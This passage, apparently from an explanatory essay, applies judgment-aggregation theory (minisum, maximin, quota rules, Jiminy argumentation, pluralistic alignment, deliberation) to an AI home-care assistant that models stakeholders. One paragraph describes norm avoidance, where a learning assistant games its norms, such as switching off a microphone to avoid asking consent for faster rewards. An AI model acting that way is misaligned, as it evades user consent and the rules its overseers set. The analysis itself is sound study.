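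The total counts how many individual answers a judgment set goes against, so overriding a narrow majority adds less to it than overriding a large one. When the majorities conflict on the home-care agenda, minisum therefore overrides the narrowest. In the original profile, all three majorities are two to one, so there is a tie. Larger groups usually give a clearer answer. If 70% of people accept each premise and 49% accept both, the narrowest majority is the 51% against a call, so the assistant calls. If 55% accept each premise but only 20% accept both, the assistant keeps the 80% majority against a call and rejects one of the premises. Premise voting would lead to a call in both cases, and conclusion voting in neither.

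Minisum can also use inconsistent or incomplete answers. If a modeled stakeholder contradicts itself, its judgment set cannot win, but the set's distance from each candidate still counts. If the stakeholder has no opinion on one question, the rule fills the gap in whichever way brings the set closest to the candidate being measured. This is useful for language models, which may not answer every question consistently.

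But the choice of distance can decide the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Duddy and Piggins that the Hamming distance counts some disagreements twice. The daughter and the user disagree about *r* only because they disagree about *q*, so arguably their distance should be 1. Duddy and Piggins instead count the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one judgment set into the other. On the home-care profile, this gives totals of 2 for accepting everything, 3 for accepting only *p*, 3 for accepting only *q* and 4 for accepting nothing. Accepting everything now has the lowest total, so there is no longer a tie and the assistant calls.

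On this agenda, the new measure counts disagreements about *p* and *q*, so minimizing it always gives the same result as premise voting. That suits an assistant that uses the judgments only as evidence. If people are entitled to a say in what happens, that is a good reason to count their views on *r* separately.

When new information arrives after the assistant has chosen a judgment set, updating that set and consulting the modeled stakeholders again can lead to different decisions. Suppose the assistant breaks the tie in favor of accepting only *p*, and a scan then confirms that the fall was serious. Its collective judgment already includes *p*, so it still does not call. But if it consults the stakeholders again, the modeled doctor will now accept *p* as well as *q* and support a call. Two of the three then accept everything, so the assistant calls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia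 of Philosophy, Dietrich and List have proved an impossibility theorem about making these two ways of updating agree. A cautious designer would have the assistant consult the models again when important facts change, instead of only editing its stored conclusions.

### Protecting the person who disagrees most

One person can disagree strongly with a result even when the total distance is small. If three people are at distances of 5, 1 and 0 from one result and 2, 2 and 2 from another, both totals are 6, but only the second spreads the disagreement evenly. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) studies two rules that account for this. The maximin rule minimizes the largest distance, and the equity rule minimizes the gap between the largest and smallest distances.

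Neither rule resolves the home-care case. The largest distance is 3 if the assistant rejects everything and 2 for each of the other sets, so maximin leaves the same three-way tie as minisum. The gap is 2 for all four sets, so the equity rule excludes none of them.

The two rules behave differently if the assistant consults only the user and the doctor. Rejecting everything puts each of them at a distance of 1, and maximin selects this result. Accepting everything puts each of them at a distance of 2. The equity rule ranks the two results equally because both have a gap of zero, so it could lead to a call that both people oppose. Botan and colleagues suggest that equity suits groups in which envy is the main concern, such as children sharing toys, but that is a weak reason to use it for a medical decision.

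Maximin has a different drawback, which is that it ignores how many people hold each view. Suppose ten relatives accept all three propositions and an eleventh rejects them all. Accepting everything leaves the eleventh relative at a distance of 3. Accepting just one premise puts the ten at a distance of 2 and the eleventh at 1, so maximin chooses one of those sets and the assistant does not call. The result would be the same with a hundred relatives in favor. This protects a minority, but it also lets one badly fitted model override everyone else. Botan and colleagues show that any rule with either egalitarian property will sometimes depart from the majority's judgments, even when those judgments are consistent.

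### Letting arguments compete

Liao and colleagues' Jiminy architecture builds arguments from each stakeholder's norms instead of counting votes. In the smart-home case, the arguments concern whom to alert about the teenager's marijuana. Liao and colleagues object to deciding moral questions by majority poll and to always ranking one party above the others.

| Argument | Source | Content | Values it promotes |
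|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Smoking is bad behavior, so alert the parents. Once they know, do not alert the police. | Health, responsibility, autonomy |
| B | Law | A minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law, so alert the police. | Health, legality |
| C | Manufacturer | The company should do good to its customers, so do not report them unless the law requires it. | Good to consumers, privacy |
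| D | Teenager | Smoking for a medical purpose does not count as illegal behavior. | None listed |
| E | The home's observations | The smoking is recreational. | None listed |

A and B attack each other, as do B and C, because each pair has opposite conclusions about the police. D attacks B's inference from smoking to illegal behavior. E attacks D by contradicting its premise that the purpose is medical.

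The system then looks for sets of arguments that it can accept together. The arguments in such a set must not attack one another, and if an outside argument attacks one of them, some member of the set must attack that argument. A preferred extension is a set of this kind to which no further arguments can be added. The smart-home case has two preferred extensions, one containing B and E, which supports alerting the police, and one containing A, C and E, which supports leaving the police out. The teenager's argument appears in neither because E attacks it and no argument attacks E.

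The system chooses between them using a ranking of values. Liao and colleagues assume the order, from highest to lowest, is legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers and health. They consider two principles for comparing sets of values. With a ranking like this one, the "democratic" principle amounts to comparing the highest value in each set, and the "elitist" principle to comparing the lowest. Only the first extension includes legality, so the democratic principle selects it and the home alerts the police. Both extensions include health, the lowest value, so they tie under the elitist principle.

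### What the ranking settles in advance

Under the democratic principle, ranking legality first settles the dispute between the parents and the law before the home detects anything. If responsibility, privacy, autonomy or the good of consumers ranked first, the home would not alert the police. If health ranked first, the two extensions would tie. More arguments from people who want the police left out would change the result only if those arguments contained a new attack or promoted a value ranked at least as high as legality. Liao and colleagues leave the number and importance of stakeholders to future work.

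They expect certification authorities to provide rankings when they approve a system for sale, although users might set their own in less critical systems. They recognize that the parties may disagree about the ranking and may need another round of argument to settle it. The parties might agree more easily on this more general question, but they would still need a way to end the dispute.

The ranking also matters for explanations, which are one of the main attractions of this approach. The home can explain that it accepted B because it rejected the arguments against it, A and C, but it rejected those because it accepted B. This explanation is circular unless it includes the ranking, so parents who want to contest the decision need to know that the home ranked legality above their autonomy.

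In the home-care case, suppose there are arguments for and against *p* and for and against *q*, and the assistant should call only if it accepts both. The arguments for and against each premise attack each other. Without a ranking, there are four preferred extensions, which correspond to the four consistent judgment sets. Two people accept *p* and only one rejects it, but this makes no difference, because the argument for *p* is the same whether one person or two make it. The method guarantees consistency here, but the choice of action depends entirely on the ranking.

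### Jiminy in three stages

*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) replaces the value ranking with a procedure that ranks the stakeholders only as a last resort. If the stakeholders' recommendations conflict, the system goes through three stages and can stop when the conflict disappears.

1. It pools the arguments, so that one stakeholder's argument can defeat another's.
2. It pools the norms, so that it can build new arguments from different stakeholders' norms.
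3. It applies rules that say which stakeholder takes priority in the current circumstances.

Their example is a smart speaker in Norway that overhears evidence of a serious danger to society. The user's norms require it to protect privacy and to report such dangers. The manufacturer's norms require it to collect data without permission when it detects a danger, and the law's norms require it to comply with the law. After the first stage, the speaker must either collect data and report the danger or protect privacy.

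The second stage makes the conflict worse, leaving the speaker with three incompatible sets of obligations instead of two. Under one of the manufacturer's norms, a company registered in Norway is doing business there. One of the law's norms requires companies doing business there to follow European data-protection rules. Neither party could build the full argument alone, but together their norms require the speaker to follow those rules, which conflicts with collecting data without permission. When Liao and colleagues replace the data-protection norm with a legal permission not to protect privacy, pooling the norms resolves the whole conflict.

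In the original version, the third stage resolves it. Its rules put the law above the manufacturer whenever the device collects data, and above the user whenever there is a danger. The speaker therefore complies with the law, follows the data-protection rules and reports the danger.

Pooling norms can also produce an action that nobody wants, as premise voting can. In the home-care case, the user believes the fall is serious and the doctor believes a call would respect her privacy. Together, these beliefs form an argument for calling, although both oppose it. Liao and colleagues note that in sensitive applications the parties might prefer to stop at the earliest stage that resolves the conflict, which could keep the system from combining one party's norms with a rival's judgments.

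Ranking stakeholders by circumstance is more flexible than one permanent ranking, but the designer still has to supply the rules, which Liao and colleagues take as given. They do prevent a stakeholder from using its own disputed opinion to trigger a rule in its favor. Suppose the home-care assistant has a rule that puts the doctor first after any fall. The doctor's arguments then defeat everyone else's on both *p* and *q*, so the assistant adopts the doctor's entire judgment set, including the doctor's view of what the user meant by privacy. In such cases, the doctor is a dictator in the theory's sense. A better rule would rank people separately for each question, but if the doctor decides *p* and the user decides *q*, the assistant can again call when all three oppose it.

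Later work has tried to make the architecture practical. The thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* uses argument-based advisers to supervise an agent that learns by trial and error. Users of such systems often have to write the norms and their exceptions by hand, so the thesis also develops an algorithm that uses data to extract the arguments behind an adviser's decisions. Neither the supervised agent nor the extraction algorithm removes the need to decide whose norms take priority when the arguments are evenly matched. The University of Luxembourg lists further work under the names DJ4ME and Dialogue Jiminy.

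### How much computation the rules need

Sequential priority takes little computation on a small agenda because the assistant goes through the questions only once. Distance-based rules can take far more. Twenty logically independent premises allow about a million consistent judgment sets, and each further one doubles that number.

In the worst case, no known method avoids this growth. Botan and colleagues show that finding a winner under the equity rule requires solving several NP problems, whose solutions are easy to check but may be very hard to find. The number of these problems grows slowly as the agenda gets longer, but each can be hard by itself. Earlier results show that maximin is about as hard, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that minisum is also very demanding to compute. If the questions have no logical connections, minisum reduces to a majority vote on each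 one, but the egalitarian rules remain hard.

A home-care assistant has only four judgment sets to compare, so computation isn't a concern. With 20 premises and 1,000 modeled stakeholders, checking every possible set takes about a billion distance calculations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds or minutes. Getting the stakeholders' 20,000 answers from a language model would probably take more computation. With 50 premises, there are about a million billion sets, so checking each one is impractical.

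For larger agendas, Botan and colleagues translate the problem into logical rules for a general-purpose solver, which often works well, although the worst cases remain hard. The average-voter rule, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is simpler. It considers only the judgment sets that people submitted and picks the one with the smallest total distance from the others. For 1,000 stakeholders, that takes at most a million comparisons, however many possible sets there are. But it can miss a compromise that nobody submitted.

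In Jiminy, the number of candidate sets of arguments can grow exponentially from one stage to the next. For decisions with a deadline, such as those of a self-driving car, Liao and colleagues suggest that the system improve its recommendation stage by stage until time runs out. A conflict that the third stage would have resolved might then remain open when the car has to act.

### Who could answer strategically

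When a rule uses one answer to settle another question, a person can sometimes gain by giving a false answer. In the home-care case, the doctor thinks a call would respect the user's privacy (*q*) but opposes it because the fall was harmless. Suppose the doctor falsely rejects *q* as well. Under the order *p*, *q*, *r*, the group now rejects *q*, so the assistant does not call. Under minisum, accepting only *p* becomes the unique winner with a total of 3, which breaks the earlier tie in favor of not calling. The doctor gets the preferred action, but for an official reason the doctor does not believe. If the assistant puts *r* to the vote first, a lie about the premises cannot change the action but can still change the recorded reasons.

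Egalitarian rules reward exaggeration because they give more weight to people whose views are further from the outcome. Botan and colleagues prove that no rule with either egalitarian property can always prevent people from gaining by lying. Their proof uses an agenda of six propositions where the only consistent options are to accept none, the first two, the first three or all six. Suppose one person accepts none and another accepts the first three. Both egalitarian rules choose the first two. If the second person pretends to accept all six, both rules choose the first three, which is what that person actually believes.

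Maximin still prevents people from gaining by staying out of the vote or by reporting the opposite of every answer, while the equity rule prevents neither. For modeled stakeholders, staying out could mean withholding the data needed to model them. If the assistant uses maximin, and people care only about how far the result is from their own judgments, they have no strategic reason to withhold that data.

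A designer could also replace the Hamming distance with the drastic distance, which is 0 if two judgment sets are identical and 1 otherwise. Minisum then picks the judgment set with the most supporters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that merging rules with this distance are strategy-proof, whereas those with the Hamming distance generally are not. But whether a rule is strategy-proof depends on what people want. A doctor who cares only about preventing the call could submit the user's judgment set, which would then have two supporters and win outright.

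These results are about people who vote, so applying them to modeled people is an inference. The people who could behave strategically are those who shape the data behind the models, such as a daughter who rates every example of a stumble as an emergency. This could work when a system fits each person's model to only a few answers. Someone who manages the user's account could also shape the user's model by choosing which of her past messages the developer sees.

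Shaping a model gives the daughter less control than lying in a single vote. She has to mislead the system before she knows which decisions will come up, and a model that rates every stumble as serious will also count in favor of check-ups she considers pointless. But a successful lie affects every later decision until someone refits the model. It is also harder to detect, because the assistant records the modeled judgment correctly and the mistake is in the data.

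With Jiminy, the stakeholders can shape their norms directly. Liao and colleagues point out that if the manufacturer and the legal system submit their norms first, a user who sees those norms before writing any may have an unfair advantage. Stakeholders could also gain an advantage through how they label their norms. If the parents could label their norm about autonomy as promoting legality too, both extensions would contain the top value and the democratic principle would no longer favor calling the police.

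The system that carries out the decision can also exploit the rules. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes norm avoidance, in which a learning agent games its norms, much as other agents exploit flaws in their reward functions. Suppose a home-care assistant must ask for the user's consent before calling unless the microphone is off. If it earns rewards for fast calls, it might learn to switch off the microphone to avoid asking.

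Computational difficulty sometimes protects a rule from manipulation, since a person who cannot work out which lie would help has less reason to tell one. Botan and colleagues leave open how hard it is to manipulate their egalitarian rules. The home-care agenda lacks this protection because each person has only four consistent judgment sets to choose from, so anyone who can predict the other two people's answers can find the best lie by trying all four.

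## Leaving questions open or giving several answers

In the home-care case, any complete and consistent set of answers goes against at least one majority. The assistant can avoid this by giving up completeness and leaving a question open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a question would presumably not be on the agenda unless somebody needed an answer, but that forming a collective view can be counterproductive when people disagree deeply.

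### How large a majority has to be

The assistant could accept a proposition only if the share of people who support it exceeds a threshold, and leave the question open if neither the proposition nor its negation gets that much support. List (2006), in *When to defer to supermajority testimony*, shows that judgments formed this way are always consistent if acceptance requires more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes, where *k* is the number of propositions in the agenda's largest minimal inconsistent set.

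To see why, suppose that *k* propositions cannot all be true, yet more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the people accept each one. Then fewer than 1/*k* of the people reject any given proposition, so those who reject at least one make up less than the whole population. Someone therefore accepts all *k*, which is impossible because everyone is consistent. At exactly (*k* − 1)/*k* the guarantee fails, because the people could divide into *k* equal groups that each reject a different proposition.

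On the home-care agenda, *k* is 3, and the original profile is such a division. The doctor rejects *p*, the user rejects *q*, and the daughter rejects not-*r*. Each proposition has two-thirds of the votes but needs more than two-thirds to be accepted, so the assistant leaves all three questions open.

The threshold rises with the number of premises. The decision about the bedroom camera has three premises, so *k* is 4 and a proposition needs more than 75% of the votes. With ten premises, it needs more than about 91%. When that threshold is too high, List suggests ruling out only the more blatant contradictions. For example, if the assistant requires more than 90%, no set of ten or fewer of its judgments can be contradictory. This holds even if each stakeholder's judgments meet only that same limited standard of consistency, which is useful when the stakeholders are simulated by language models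 that contradict themselves over a long series of answers.

The threshold can also differ between propositions. Dietrich and List (2007) show in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* that, to guarantee consistency among *n* people, the vote thresholds for the propositions in each minimal inconsistent set must add up to more than *n*(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of propositions in the set. With three stakeholders, the thresholds for *p*, *q* and not-*r* must therefore total at least 7. The assistant could require all three votes for not-*r* and two for everything else. In the original profile, it would then accept *p* and *q* and leave *r* open. The number of these conditions depends only on the agenda, so a designer can check a rule for 1,000 modeled stakeholders without going through their possible profiles.

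A fixed threshold sometimes leaves questions open for no good reason. If 60 of 100 people share the daughter's judgment set and the other 40 reject everything, the majority judgments are consistent, but none passes a two-thirds threshold. *Local Supermajorities* (Cariani 2015) studies rules that adjust the threshold to the profile. It characterizes them using the principle that a group should adopt any judgment set that a majority of its members accept.

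### Accepting what follows from accepted judgments

An assistant that accepts *p* and *q* but leaves *r* open is consistent, but its judgments imply that it should call. It violates deductive closure, which requires it to accept every proposition on the agenda that follows from those it already accepts. List compares this to the lottery paradox, in which someone believes of each ticket that it will lose but also believes that one will win. If *k* is 3 or more, the only uniform threshold that guarantees closure is unanimity.

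An AI system that reasons from its stored judgments would probably draw the missing conclusion itself. Suppose 40 of 100 people accept both premises and the conclusion, 30 accept only *p*, and 30 accept only *q*. Each premise passes a two-thirds threshold with 70 votes, so the assistant infers that it should call, although 60 people oppose calling. In effect, it votes on the premises with a higher threshold and gives up independence. The threshold does limit how unpopular the inferred action can be, because if more than two-thirds accept each premise, then more than one-third accept both and therefore want the call.

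A designer who wants to keep both closure and independence has few rules to choose from. Dietrich and List (2006), in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, prove that if an agenda is pair-negatable and path-connected, the only rules that satisfy closure, independence, universal domain and unanimity preservation are oligarchies. An oligarchy accepts exactly those propositions that every member of a fixed group, the oligarchs, accepts. Gärdenfors (2006) proved the first result of this kind in *A representation theorem for voting with logical consequences*.

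The home-care agenda is not path-connected, so the theorem needs systematicity there, not just independence. In the proof, as before, a group is winning if the assistant accepts a proposition whenever exactly that group accepts it.

1. If two groups win, the people in both also form a winning group. The earlier argument for this still works, because closure requires the assistant to accept *r* once it accepts both premises.
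2. If a group wins, so does any larger group that contains it. Let the smaller group accept everything and let the rest of the larger group accept only *p*. The assistant accepts *r*, so it must accept *p*, which the larger group supports.
3. The group of all stakeholders wins and the empty group does not, because the rule preserves unanimity.

The oligarchs are the people who belong to every winning group. By the first step, they form a winning group themselves. By the second, any group that includes all of them also wins, and by the third, there is at least one oligarch. The original profile shows what the assistant would accept under different oligarchies.

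| Oligarchs | Accepted | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter and user | *p* | *q*, *r* |
| Daughter and doctor | *q* | *p*, *r* |
| User and doctor | not-*r* | *p*, *q* |
| All three | nothing | *p*, *q*, *r* |

An oligarchy leaves a question open when the oligarchs disagree, whereas the earlier rule rejects whatever lacks unanimous support. Everyone is an oligarch if the rule must be anonymous, but if it must be complete, a single dictator is the only oligarch.

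With independence alone, the home-care agenda allows some milder rules. For example, the assistant could require all three votes for a "yes" to any question and two for a "no". It would then decide not to call and leave both premises open, without contradicting itself or ignoring an implication. But this rule favors "no" on every question, and it stops working once the connection rule is added to the agenda, because the expanded agenda is path-connected.

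Letting the modeled stakeholders answer "unsure" does not help either. Dietrich and List prove the same theorem for individuals who leave some questions open. Unanimity also becomes rare in a large group. If all the real people agree on a proposition, but each model has an independent 1% chance of getting its person's view wrong, 100 models will be unanimous about 37% of the time, and 1,000 models about 0.004% of the time.

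Dietrich and List conclude that a group has to relax either closure or, perhaps better, independence. Relaxing closure would be awkward for a home-care assistant. If it records on Monday that the user's fall was serious and learns on Tuesday that a call would respect their privacy, its designer would have to stop it from drawing conclusions from the two together.

### Silence on the action favors one side

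An assistant with no view on *r* still either calls or does not call. Suppose that 66 of 100 modeled stakeholders want a call and the assistant requires more than two-thirds. The question stays open, so the assistant does not call, and the other 34 get the result they wanted. The voting rule treats *r* and not-*r* alike, but adding a default favors one of them. The designer would have to justify this presumption against calling, as courts can justify the presumption of innocence.

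To choose the more cautious option as the default, the designer would have to decide which mistake is worse, since calling could invade someone's privacy and not calling could leave an injury untreated. That decision would settle every case in which the stakeholders do not agree strongly enough.

Asking the real people is often better. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, recommend that a system ask, abstain or pass the decision to someone else if it lacks information. If people have a stable disagreement about values, the system should present several positions, adapt to a legitimate context or involve the people in the decision. In the home-care case, the assistant could ask the user whether she hit her head, which bears on *p*, and what she meant by her request, which bears on *q*, but no further fact would settle whether a serious fall is enough reason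 to override her wishes.

Asking has limits, though. The assistant cannot ask the daughter whether to tell her about the fall without revealing that it happened. The doctor may be asleep, and the user's answers are less reliable if the fall has left her confused. Language models also don't reliably ask unless they are designed to. Bao and colleagues ran a small test of four models on 91 invented prompts and judged that only 13.7% of responses properly handled the conflict, disagreement or missing information, or 27.2% including partial successes. They argue that common evaluations make this worse by scoring a model that asks a question as less helpful than one that answers at once.

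The assistant could instead take a partial action that it can later reverse, such as waiting ten minutes and asking the user again. All three stakeholders might accept this, so it could pass even a unanimity rule. Whether waiting is really reversible depends on *p*. If the user only stumbled, a ten-minute delay does no harm, but if she is bleeding internally, she cannot recover the lost time. Calling the family is even harder to reverse, because the assistant cannot take back what it tells them.

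These replies work best together. The assistant could ask the user first, wait for a limited time if her answer doesn't settle the matter, and then follow a default that she and her family had agreed on before any fall. The assistant would still need the default, but fewer decisions would depend on it.

### Three kinds of pluralism

An AI system can give more than one answer instead of leaving a question open. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of pluralism.

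- Overton pluralism: the model presents the full range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
- Steerable pluralism: the model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone has specified.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat these as separate claims that need separate evidence. They also note that combining judgments can be useful when a system must choose an action.

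Suppose the user asks the assistant whether her family should know about the fall. An Overton answer would describe the daughter's view, the user's and the doctor's, each with its reasons. Each view is consistent, and the assistant adopts none of them. The assistant still needs a rule for which views count as reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum level of support in a poll. This minimum should apply to whole judgment sets. If the assistant instead selected popular propositions one at a time, *p*, *q* and not-*r* would each have two supporters, and a summary that merged them would repeat the original contradiction.

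Overton pluralism, which presents several reasonable answers, avoids aggregation when a reader can make the decision. Here the user can read the three views and decide for herself, which gives her sole control. If she cannot respond, the assistant must choose an action, and it needs more than the list of views to do so. The list could also make a rare view seem as well supported as a common one, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each has.

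Steerable pluralism avoids aggregation when different people can receive different responses. The assistant could explain the same fall to the doctor in medical terms and to the user in plain ones. A call to the family, however, affects everyone at once. The assistant would call if someone steered it to the daughter's perspective, but not to the user's or the doctor's, so whoever chooses the perspective decides whether it calls. Steering it to a group, such as adult children of elderly patients, brings back the problem of aggregation because the group's members may disagree.

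The assistant must reproduce a perspective's reasons as well as its decisions. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared language models across organizations' decisions and found that, in one domain, the models' outputs were similarly accurate even though the models differed greatly in how faithfully they followed the decision process. Similarly, an assistant steered to the user could refuse to call because it considers the fall harmless, which is the doctor's reason rather than the user's. Its decision on Monday would match the user's, but on Tuesday it would wrongly refuse to book a check-up.

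With distributional pluralism, consistency depends on what the system samples. If it samples whole judgment sets, each answer is consistent. If it matches the population on each question separately, it accepts *p* and *q* two-thirds of the time each and *r* one-third of the time. When those three answers are sampled independently, they break the connection rule about 48% of the time, even though each share matches the population. When a single action is needed, the system must either take the most common answer, which is a vote, or act on a random sample. Sorensen and colleagues warn that randomness is undesirable where a model's behavior needs tight control.

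### Modular Pluralism

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) implements all three kinds with one large language model and a set of smaller "community" models. The default six were trained on news or social media from the political left, center and right. Each community model first writes a comment on the user's question. For an Overton answer, the large model summarizes the comments. For a steerable answer, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested perspective and bases its answer on that. For a distributional answer, it calculates the probability of each possible answer once per comment, then averages the results with weights such as each party's share of registered voters.

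The system improved on simpler methods in all three modes. Its answers covered 68.5% more of the relevant values on average. In one steerable test, ChatGPT had to decide whether a given value supported an action, opposed it or could do either. It was right 73% of the time with the community models, 66% with an instruction to be pluralistic and 60% with neither. In the distributional mode, the distance between the system's answers and national survey results fell by 14.9% on average, with a drop of 25.8% for the United States and 9.3% for Nigeria. The community models were trained mostly on American sources. Adding a community model trained on texts about African culture reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by an average of 6.7%, without retraining the large model.

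The summaries are less faithful than the method's structure suggests. On average, they reflected only 51.2% of the community models' comments, and 33.8% of their sentences contained something that no community model had provided. *Modular Pluralism* describes these additions as partly beneficial, since a strong model may supply perspectives that the communities lack. But in an assistant that represents three particular people, they would mix the summarizing model's opinions with those of the three people.

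None of the three modes selects an action for people who disagree. The summary leaves the choice to the reader, the steerable mode lets one community determine the answer, and the average gives probabilities that still require a decision rule. The community models produce free-form comments instead of judging each premise, so the system has no direct way to detect conflicting majorities.

Later researchers have questioned both the community models and the need for so many parts. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, objects that Modular Pluralism assumes each community model represents its population well, which is hard to test. He instead trained one small model directly on survey answers. Its average distance from the human answers was 0.13 on new questions, compared with 0.22 for the original model across the whole dataset. In a separate experiment,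 a model he trained on game-show survey answers lost some creative ability. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) also trains a single small model, partly to avoid needing another model to write the summary. A single model is simpler to run, but it produces no separate comments that a user could check to see whose view shaped the answer. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) uses Modular Pluralism as a baseline for its own role-based method.

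### Choosing one stakeholder at random

Under random dictatorship, the assistant draws one modeled stakeholder by lot, adopts that person's whole judgment set, and acts on it. The result is always complete and consistent because every individual's judgment set is. In the home-care case, the assistant calls with a probability of one-third.

This lottery has several advantages over voting. Everyone has the same chance of being drawn, and the probability that the assistant accepts a proposition equals the share of people who accept it. People who care only about the result gain nothing by lying, because their answers matter only if they are drawn, and in that case the truth serves them best. The lottery also never overrides a unanimous decision, so the bedroom camera stays off. It does not refute the impossibility theorems, which concern rules that give one fixed result for each profile. After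 the draw, the assistant follows one person's judgments whatever the others think, which makes that person a dictator.

The main drawback is that the assistant is only as reliable as the person it draws. In the earlier example with 70% accuracy on each premise, it makes the right decision only 49% of the time when both premises are true. Modeling more people does not improve this, though it makes premise voting almost always right. Extreme views also win occasionally. If one of 100 relatives wants the police called after every stumble, the assistant will call them after about one stumble in 100. A designer could exclude unreasonable judgment sets before the draw, but would again need a rule for what is reasonable.

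Separate draws can also lead to contradictory decisions. If the assistant makes a new draw for each of Monday's call, Tuesday's check-up and Friday's summary, the three decisions conflict about 48% of the time, as in the earlier sampling example. One draw for the whole week prevents this but gives one person control for that week. Drawing also makes decisions hard to contest. The daughter might prove that the fall was serious, but if the assistant had drawn the doctor, her argument would matter only if it changed the modeled doctor's judgment. And unless the system records each draw, its operator could repeat the draw until they got the result they wanted.

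The lottery is better suited to choices like a film or miniature golf, because each child is entitled to a say, neither choice is a mistake, and a child who loses this time has the same chance next time.

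## Deliberation among the modeled stakeholders

The conflict between majorities also disappears if people disagree only in certain patterns. An assistant that relies on this gives up universal domain, the requirement that its rule work for every profile. It therefore needs a reason to expect one of those patterns. Some political theorists think discussion tends to produce these patterns, and several AI systems now arrange discussions among people or among models.

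### Disagreement along one line

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two such patterns. A profile has the simpler one, unidimensional alignment, if the people can line up in a single order so that, for every proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. Suppose that after a different fall the assistant models five people, listed here from most to least willing to involve the family.

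| Modeled stakeholder | *p*: serious health risk | *q*: respects her privacy | *r*: tell the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | yes | yes | yes |
| Son | yes | yes | yes |
| Nurse | yes | no | no |
| User | no | no | no |
| Doctor | no | no | no |
| Majority | yes | no | no |

The majority's judgments match the nurse's because the nurse stands in the middle. If the middle person accepts a proposition, so does everyone on at least one side, so at least three of the five people accept it. The same holds for rejection. The majority therefore always adopts the middle person's judgment set, which is consistent because that person is. The nurse is not a dictator, since different opinions could put someone else in the middle.

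The stakeholders in the original home-care profile cannot form such a line. Anyone who is alone in an opinion has to stand at one of the line's two ends, but three people in this profile are alone in an opinion. Only the doctor rejects *p*, only the user rejects *q*, and only the daughter accepts *r*.

The other pattern, value restriction, is less demanding in general. It requires every minimal inconsistent set on the agenda to contain two propositions that nobody accepts together. Any two majorities share a member, so those two propositions cannot both win a majority, and majorities therefore cannot accept every proposition in the set. The home-care profile violates this condition too, because in the set *p*, *q* and not-*r*, the daughter accepts *p* and *q*, the user accepts *p* and not-*r*, and the doctor accepts *q* and not-*r*.

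On the home-care agenda, each of the two conditions holds exactly when at least one of the three judgment sets in the original profile has no supporters. Among 1,000 modeled stakeholders, one supporter of each set is enough to violate both conditions, even if the majority judgments are consistent. Large groups will therefore rarely satisfy either condition exactly, though they may come close.

In the original group of three, one changed judgment is enough to remove the conflict. Suppose the doctor comes to think that a call would violate the user's privacy. The daughter now accepts everything, the user accepts only *p*, and the doctor accepts nothing. All three still disagree, but they can be ordered by how much they accept, with the user in the middle, so the assistant does not call. If the doctor instead comes to think that the fall was serious, the conflict also disappears but the assistant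 calls, so whatever changes the doctor's mind also determines what the assistant does.

### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Theorists distinguish substantive agreement, or agreement on what to do, from meta-agreement, or agreement on what the dispute is about. For example, people discussing energy policy might come to see it as a trade-off between cost and the environment, with coal at one end, wind at the other and natural gas in between. They could still disagree about which is best, but each person would like the other options less the further they were from that person's favorite. Rankings that fit a common order in this way are single-peaked. With an odd number of people, the median person's favorite then beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, as in unidimensional alignment, and majority preferences cannot form a cycle.

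List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether discussion brings people closer to this structure. They used nine deliberative polls covering 13 issues, such as electricity supply in Texas and whether Australia should become a republic. In each poll, organizers interviewed a random sample of the public and sent them balanced briefing materials. The participants then spent a weekend in moderated small groups, put questions to experts and politicians, and answered the original questions again. For each issue, List and colleagues found the order of the options that fitted the most participants' rankings, and measured the share of participants it fitted.

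That share rose by an average of 10 percentage points. It rose by 13 points on the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention, and did not rise on the three most prominent issues. List and colleagues suggest that people had already discussed the prominent ones in everyday life. The largest increase, from 52% to 80%, concerned how towns around New Haven should share property taxes. Learning also seems to matter, since participants who did well on factual questions at the end moved 15 points closer to a common structure, compared with 5 points for the others.

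Although participants came to agree more about what divided them, they did not generally agree more on the answer. The chance that two randomly chosen participants had the same first choice fell by about 5 points on average and rose on only four issues.

The polls are weaker evidence for judgment aggregation than for preference aggregation, because participants ranked options rather than judging connected propositions. The discussions also had no deadlock to remove, since every issue already had an option that no other could defeat in a majority vote. Deliberation did change which option that was on eight of the 13 issues.

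Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, object that meta-agreement may demand more of people than substantive agreement does, and that it leaves little room for pluralism. In the home-care case, for example, the user may regard the danger of a fall and her right to privacy as separate questions. To be placed on the same scale as the other stakeholders, she might have to treat both as part of a single question, such as how much to involve her family.

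Deliberation can also create irrational group preferences. In the computer simulations in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) found that this tended to happen when participants were strongly biased toward their own opinions, whether or not they reached meta-agreement.

A further problem arises if people revise their judgments one proposition at a time. List (2009), in *Group communication and the transformation of judgments*, proves that under some initially plausible conditions, discussion cannot change anyone's opinions. He concludes that deliberation has to address connected propositions together. If each person in the home-care case simply adopts the majority view on each question, all three will accept *p*, *q* and not-*r*. Each person's judgments will then be inconsistent, not just the group's. Modeled stakeholders that defer to the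 majority could easily become inconsistent in the same way.

### The Habermas Machine

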